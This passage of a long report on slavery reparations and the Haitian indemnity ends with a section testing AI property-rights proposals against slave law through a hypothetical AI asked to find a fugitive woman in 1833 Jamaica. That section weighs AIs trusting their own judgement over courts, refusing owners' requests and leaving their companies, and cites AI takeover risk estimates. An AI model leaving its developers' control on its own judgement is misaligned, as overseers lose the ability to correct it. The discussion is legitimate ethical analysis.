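CARICOM welcomed the offer of an apology and talks but insisted that reparatory justice remain central to them (Richardson, *Caricom*, 2026). During the summit Burnham approved about £40 million in Caribbean aid over three years, partly for infrastructure (Jamaica Observer, *UK PM to give Caribbean £40m in aid amid calls for reparations*, 2026). On 4 November his foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called reparations "not feasible", according to Euronews' *Slavery reparations 'not feasible' for UK, foreign minister says* (2026). The government had offered to discuss the legacy of slavery but ruled out paying for it, although Bousquet's headline announced that Britain had agreed to start discussing reparations.

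CARICOM does not accept aid as a substitute for reparations because donors, unlike debtors, can decide how much to pay and when to stop. French deputies made the same distinction in their resolution on Haiti. Debt relief and aid might still do more good than a cheque of the same size.

### Gifts from the heirs

Some descendants of slaveholders have given money themselves without waiting for their governments to act. The Trevelyan family held about 1,000 enslaved people on Grenada and received roughly £27,000 in compensation by one account and £34,000 by another. In February 2023 Laura Trevelyan, then a BBC journalist, travelled to Grenada with relatives to apologise and gave £100,000 for education. This was about 3 per cent of the lower compensation figure, which would be a little over £3 million at today's prices.

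Six months later, descendants of John Gladstone, one of the largest recipients of compensation, apologised in Guyana and promised £100,000 to a research centre at its university. Charles Gladstone, Laura Trevelyan and the present Earl of Harewood had by then helped to found Heirs of Slavery, a group of descendants who support CARICOM's plan. In France, Pierre Guillon de Princé, whose ancestors in Nantes owned slave ships, apologised in April 2026 for their acts, according to Gustave and colleagues.

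These gifts are a small, voluntary kind of reparation. They do not return the compensation, because that money came from the British Treasury. They also cannot replace a public payment, because most of the 1834 awards were spent or divided among heirs long ago, and only the families who feel responsible will give. Their main effect may be political, since a minister can hardly say that nobody today bears any responsibility when Gladstone's descendants have publicly accepted some.

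### Old laws and dead parties

Debray's committee argued that Haiti's claim would require applying modern law to acts that were lawful at the time. Burnham made the same point about slavery by referring to "different laws". Courts generally judge an act by the law of its time, so Haiti would probably lose in court.

A parliament is free to pay anyway. Amnesty International (2025) argues that France also has a duty under present human rights law to provide reparations. This argument avoids judging the past by new rules, but it makes the claim depend on harm that Haitians still suffer, and that harm is harder to trace to the indemnity than the payments are.

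Claims can also fail because of time limits on lawsuits. In 2023 France's highest civil court rejected a claim for reparations by descendants of enslaved people in Martinique, partly for this reason. Legislators set such limits because witnesses die, papers disappear and people need to know that old disputes are over. The first two reasons hardly apply to Haiti, whose payments are recorded in the French archives. The third has more force, because Haiti's governments apparently made no formal demand for the money between the last payment and 2003. But for much of that time they were in no position to make one, and a legislature can always waive a time limit.

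Burnham also said that British people today had "played no personal part" in slavery. That is true, but taxpayers routinely pay debts that earlier governments took on. France expected the same of Haitians, and most of those who paid the last instalments had not been born in 1825. If that debt could pass between generations in Haiti, it is hard to see why an obligation to repay Haiti could not pass between generations in France.

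This reply works best where the state or community on each side of the original wrong still exists. Gustave and colleagues cite New Zealand, which in 2022 agreed to pay a Māori tribe NZ$177 million and return 36 culturally important sites for wrongs that began in the nineteenth century. Most Caribbean states became independent only from the 1960s, so their governments have a weaker link to the original victims and have to claim on behalf of the descendants.

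It is difficult to argue that slavery left the descendants of enslaved people worse off, because without it their ancestors would not have met and they would never have been born. In 1972 the philosopher Bernard Boxill suggested that the descendants instead inherited a claim from their ancestors, who were owed redress in their own lifetimes and did not get it. An heir can collect an unpaid debt without showing that he would be better off if the debtor had never existed.

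### Waldron's water holes

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, raised a more fundamental objection in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). He wrote mainly about land that settlers had taken from Māori and other indigenous peoples. He accepted that the taking was unjust but doubted that this could determine who should own the land now.

Part of Waldron's argument is that the question of what would have happened without the wrong may have no answer, because it depends on free choices that nobody ever made. Suppose a thief took a farm in 1860. To put the owner's great-grandchildren where they would have been without the theft, a court must know what the owner would have done with the farm. He might have kept it, sold it or gambled it away.

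Magali Bessone, a French philosopher who supports reparation, shows how serious this problem is for Haiti in *Haïti : Contre la domination (néo)coloniale, pour une justice réparatrice* (2026). She lists several alternative histories that one might compare with the real one. France could have recognised Haiti in 1804. It could have done so in 1825 and asked for nothing, or for the smaller indemnity Pétion had suggested. Or it might never have had a slave colony there. Each leads to a different present, and in all of them Haiti could still have had earthquakes and corrupt rulers.

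She first answers with an argument from the philosopher Janna Thompson, who would put the burden of proof on those who reject reparations. On this view, justice gives priority to the reasons of the people who are worst off, so Haitians should not have to prove a connection that is hard to trace after two centuries. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to pay when the evidence is unclear, but it does not help decide how much to pay.

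Waldron's argument largely does not affect claims for restitution. Haiti can ask for what it paid without knowing how rich it would have become, just as the victim of a theft can ask for his money back without explaining how he would have spent it. The argument is much more damaging to claims for lost growth, which depend on estimating how rich Haiti would have become.

Waldron's better-known argument is about changed circumstances. In his example, several groups live on a dry plain, each with its own water hole and enough to drink. One group forces its way to another's hole and insists on sharing it, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every hole but that one. The intruders now have a right to share the water, because otherwise they would die. Waldron says the new circumstances have superseded the injustice. Ownership was legitimate only in the conditions that justified it, so if those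 conditions change enough, the old owner's claim to exclude others can lapse.

Waldron's argument is persuasive about land on which millions of other people now live. It has little force against Haiti's claim, because circumstances have changed in the opposite direction. France is one of the richest countries in the world, Haiti is the poorest in the Americas, and nobody in France depends on the money as the intruders in Waldron's example depended on the water. Waldron thinks resources should follow present needs, which by itself would favour sending money from France to Haiti. But the reason for paying would then be Haiti's present need, and the amount would no longer depend on what Charles X took.

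In *La justice réparatrice*, another extract from her book *Ce que nous devons à Haïti* (What We Owe Haiti), Bessone also looks to the present, arguing for transforming the world rather than correcting the past. But she gives history more weight than Waldron does, because she thinks it helps to justify present duties and motivates people to fulfil them. Every rich country has a general duty to help poor ones, so each can wait for the others to act, whereas the indemnity gives France in particular a reason to act. But a broad transformation is much harder to define than a repayment, and a government could promise to work towards one indefinitely without repaying any money.

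### Adding the interest

Even if France agreed to return exactly what it took, it would have to decide whether to add interest. The New York Times's total of $560 million, in 2021 prices, adjusts only for inflation. If Haiti had paid all of it in 1857, halfway between the first payment and the last, and France repaid it in 2021, any interest would cover 164 years.

With simple interest at 3 per cent, France would owe an extra $16.8 million for every year of delay, which brings the total to $3.3 billion. With compound interest, each year's interest earns interest too. The sum grows by a factor of 1.03 every year, or about 127 over the whole period, which brings the total to $71 billion.

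| Yearly rate, above inflation | Total with simple interest | Total with compound interest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.56 billion | $0.56 billion |
| 1 per cent | $1.5 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2 per cent | $2.4 billion | $14 billion |
| 3 per cent | $3.3 billion | $71 billion |
| 5 per cent | $5.2 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Haiti can argue for an interest rate of 3 per cent, which French bondholders accepted from it after 1839. It also paid late fees when it fell behind, so charging France for delay is hardly unfair. Aristide's figure of $21.7 billion is consistent with compound growth of about 2.8 per cent a year on the same payments.

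Compound interest is harder to justify. Like the imaginary fund of Oosterlinck and colleagues, it depends on the assumption that Haiti would never have spent the money, which again raises Waldron's question about choices nobody made. French courts add interest to interest only when a contract or a judgment provides for it. Actual lenders to the French state did far worse than the figures in the right-hand column, because French prices rose about a hundredfold between 1913 and 1950 and wiped out most of the value of old government bonds.

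Simple interest at 3 per cent seems the easiest figure to defend, though a committee could reasonably choose another. Returning the payments without interest would cost about 0.03 per cent of annual French public spending.

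## Would an AI built to respect property have sided with the slaveholders?

Abolition forced legislatures to decide how far to protect property that many members thought nobody should hold. Some writers on artificial intelligence now want to build AI systems that respect property, hoping that machines far more capable than people will then leave people alone. Slaveholders are a hard test of this idea because the courts recognized the people they enslaved as their legal property.

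### Why some writers want AI to respect property

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that good law matters more than giving AI the right values, which is the goal of many people who worry about AI. He compares the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who will not rob him, whatever their tastes. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson writes, people will mostly need them to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". In a companion post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts and treaties have long kept the peace between strangers.

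*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the problem that law protects the weak only while most of the powerful want to enforce it, and they could change their minds.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to explain why powerful AI systems would not take people's property. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing.

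Assadi expects many kinds of AI, of varying capability, and wants those with lasting goals to own property too. If people no longer did useful work and lived on their investments, the most capable AI systems could rob them, but the weaker ones would see owners losing everything because they had become useless. Newer models will eventually make the weaker systems useless as well. In Daniel Filan's February 2026 podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi adds that the weaker systems might then refuse to work for the same wages. The theft could therefore hurt even an AI that had no fear for its own property.

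Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), also want AI systems to hold property, make contracts and sue. They expect peace to last because people and machines will profit from trading with each other. Assadi's version is meant to work even if people have no labour worth buying, but it fails if one AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy, because that AI wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

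### The precedent argument with different owners

Assadi's reasoning has the same form as the precedent argument, which a banker could use to defend planters he despised. In both, a bystander protects other people's holdings because he fears for his own, regardless of how the owners acquired them. An AI that reasoned only this way in 1833 would have counted enslaved people among the holdings to protect.

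Fear of being next did not protect enslaved people, because slaveholders had little reason to worry that someone would enslave them in turn. Colonial law determined who could be enslaved largely by ancestry. Filan makes a similar point about animals, noting that people kill pigs even though they may one day want more powerful minds to spare them. Assadi replies that pigs do not observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how a future AI might judge their example.

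Assadi does not defend slavery. When Filan asked what people would own if they no longer owned AI systems, Assadi answered that they could own basically anything else. Assadi said people had once owned slaves along with the things they own today, "but now nobody owns slaves anymore." A society can abolish one kind of property and keep the rest, as the United States and Brazil did. This poses a problem for Assadi's mechanism, because if governments could end property in people without frightening bondholders, AI systems might be able to end human ownership without frightening one another.

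Whether AI systems could take people's property without putting their own at risk would depend on their reason for taking it. Abolitionists held that nobody can own a person, which is no reason to seize a bond. If AI systems took people's property because the owners no longer worked, the same reason would apply to any AI that expected to become obsolete. In that case, Assadi has a better argument than the slaveholders had. But if they took it because the owners were human, the reason wouldn't apply to any AI.

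Assadi's argument also works mainly against total expropriation. Filan asked about taking only part of what people own, and the two discussed Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans. As Assadi describes it, Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming, which needed less land, and then to give up most of the rest in a semi-coerced sale. Assadi called this economically rational and added, "I'm not saying it was just." He considered Andrew Jackson's later seizure of Cherokee land irrational by comparison, because other tribes learned from it not to trust the United States.

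By that logic, an AI could take a lot from people without alarming other owners. It could also have accepted an abolition that freed enslaved people without compensating the planters but let the planters keep their land. It might have decided that slavery itself threatened property. Assadi recalls that after Nat Turner's rebellion in Virginia in 1831, someone in the state's debate over abolition compared slaveholding to farming tigers, which might pay the farmer but endangered his neighbours. The fear of being next therefore doesn't determine which side the AI would have taken.

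### A fugitive in Jamaica

Nobody seems to have published a test of these proposals against slave law. The closest example is a thought experiment in *Alignment Through Rational AI*, in which people in the 1800s align a superintelligence with their own values and it permits slavery. That example concerns values in general. The reasoning about property that follows is original to this report.

Early in 1833 a woman leaves a Jamaican sugar estate at night and finds work in Kingston under another name. Under Jamaican law she is still her owner's property. The island's workhouses lock up suspected runaways and advertise them in the newspapers so that owners can collect them. Her owner asks an AI to compare the estate's description of her with lists of lodgers and market sellers in the town.

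What the AI does depends on what its builders meant by respecting property. They could have given it any of these rules:

- **Existing title:** Protect whatever the courts now say people own, and treat any loss of it without full payment as theft.
- **Persons first:** Protect each person's body and labour before anyone's claim to own anything else.
- **Lawful change:** Protect whatever the courts now say people own, but accept any change that a legislature lawfully makes.

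The compensation figures below use Jamaica's average valuation and payment per person.

| Rule | Early in 1833 | From 1 August 1834 | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing title | The AI finds her for the owner | It accepts her freedom only if the owner receives her full value | About £45 to the owner |
| Persons first | It refuses | It treats her as free and will not enforce apprenticeship | Nothing owed to the owner, and back wages owed to her |
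| Lawful change | It finds her for the owner | It stops treating her as property but holds her to apprenticeship | About £20 to the owner, as Parliament decided |

### Enforcing title as it stands

The best thing about the existing-title rule is that everyone can predict what the AI will do. Much of the world's land was taken by conquest or fraud at some point, so an AI that could cancel unjust titles would find grounds to cancel many, and the owners might have nobody to appeal to. Someone who fears powerful AIs more than bad laws could reasonably want one that never chooses between titles.

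An AI built to respect property would hunt down a woman who escaped slavery, probably better than any slave catcher could. Slaveholders never had complete control, because people ran away and hid. In Brazil, mass flight from the coffee plantations helped end slavery. Machines that found every runaway could have kept people enslaved there for years longer.

This AI would also have objected to the Act of 1833. Parliament paid the owners less than half of the commissioners' valuation, so the AI would have counted the rest, about £25 million, as stolen from them. It would not have counted the labour they received through apprenticeship as compensation unless its builders had told it to accept payment in labour.

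Hanson's wording gives an AI some grounds for not siding with the slaveholders. He asks for a "mutually acceptable" law, and his retired person fears the theft of "life, limb, or livelihood" as well as goods. Jamaican slave law was hardly acceptable to the woman in Kingston, and it gave her livelihood to someone else. But an AI that reasoned this way would have to decide whose acceptance counted, and the existing-title rule was supposed to spare it such decisions.

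### Putting the person first

Only the persons-first rule keeps the woman free in early 1833. It also fits one of the oldest justifications for property, that people own what they make because they own their labour. If a planter can own her labour, that justification fails for everyone. The American Anti-Slavery Society made a similar argument.

The owner has no claim to compensation under this rule, but the AI could still help Parliament pay planters a ransom to get the Act passed, provided the money did not come out of the enslaved woman's labour. It would have refused to enforce apprenticeship because that took part of the payment from her labour.

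The drawback is that the AI has to judge who counts as a person, which was the point in dispute. Colonists accepted that a woman on a sugar estate was human but denied that this gave her any right to herself. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) calls slaves "a complicated hybrid category", part person and part object. It distinguishes corporations, which exist as persons only because the law creates them, from human beings, whose personhood the law merely recognises. An AI that relied on Jamaica's statutes to decide whether the woman was a person would class her as a chattel and send her back. To protect her, it would have to trust its own judgement over that of the courts.

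The AI would get that judgement from whoever built it, at least at first. If Jamaican planters had trained it, it might have concluded that only white people owned themselves. A modern AI would have to make the same judgement about animals, unborn children and itself. Salib and Goldstein note that AI systems are by default the property of the companies that create them. An AI that decided it was a person would have the same grounds for leaving its company as the woman had for leaving the estate.

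Assadi would let some AI systems do this, which again raises the question of compensation. A company that has paid to train an AI loses its investment if the AI can keep all its wages. Assadi's main answer is that companies would train AI systems to want to hand over their wages, which would give the companies a commercial reason to get the systems' goals right. *Consider granting AIs freedom* likewise suggests that an AI aligned with people could donate its income to them.

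Assadi also mentions a compromise in which the company keeps a share of the AI's earnings. Similarly, Pennsylvania's free-womb law had children repay the cost of their upbringing with years of service. But masters could not create children who wanted to hand over their wages. If an AI is a person, its willingness to pay is weak evidence of consent when the company that receives the money created that willingness.

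### Following lawful change

An AI under the lawful-change rule would neither abolish slavery nor obstruct Parliament when it did, and it would need no payment to change sides. The strongest argument for the rule is that it leaves people in charge of what can be owned. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), expect AI agents to be able to keep track of changes in the law. They also argue that in a republic the law, though imperfect, has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. But the woman in Kingston had no vote for the Jamaican assembly or for Parliament, so the argument from legitimacy gives her little reason to accept their decisions.

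If the owner had repeated his request in July 1834, after Parliament passed the Abolition Act but before it took effect, the AI would still have found her for him. A month later it would have agreed with the governor of British Guiana that Damon and the other apprentices owed their unpaid hours of work.

This AI would have followed the law on compensation rather than a view of its own. It would have helped pay slaveholders in Washington in 1862 and refused to pay them after the Fourteenth Amendment. In Haiti, it would first have had to choose between French and Haitian law, because the colonists still owned estates under French law that Haiti had lawfully confiscated.

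The law can also change for the worse. After Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, an AI following this rule in Guadeloupe would have helped round up people who had been free for eight years. Its builders could have told it to accept laws that free people and reject laws that enslave them. That instruction would have protected people in Guadeloupe, but not the woman in Jamaica, who was already enslaved. It would also have required the AI to know who counts as a person.

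Lawful change may depend on people who break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. If an AI had warned Jamaica's planters in time to prevent the 1831 rising, abolition might have come later.

American judges who opposed slavery faced a similar choice. *Are Judges Bound to Enforce Unjust Laws?* describes a dispute between two abolitionists in the 1840s. Wendell Phillips thought that a judge whose oath required him to enforce slave law should resign, while Lysander Spooner thought the judge should stay and rule justly regardless of the law.

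An AI that followed Phillips would refuse to search for the woman but do nothing to hide her. It would still have to judge that the owner's request was wrong, though a mistaken refusal would do much less harm than a mistaken capture. An AI's refusal might also achieve more than a judge's. A government could replace a judge who resigned, but if every copy of the AI refused, the owner would have to go back to advertising for her in the newspapers.
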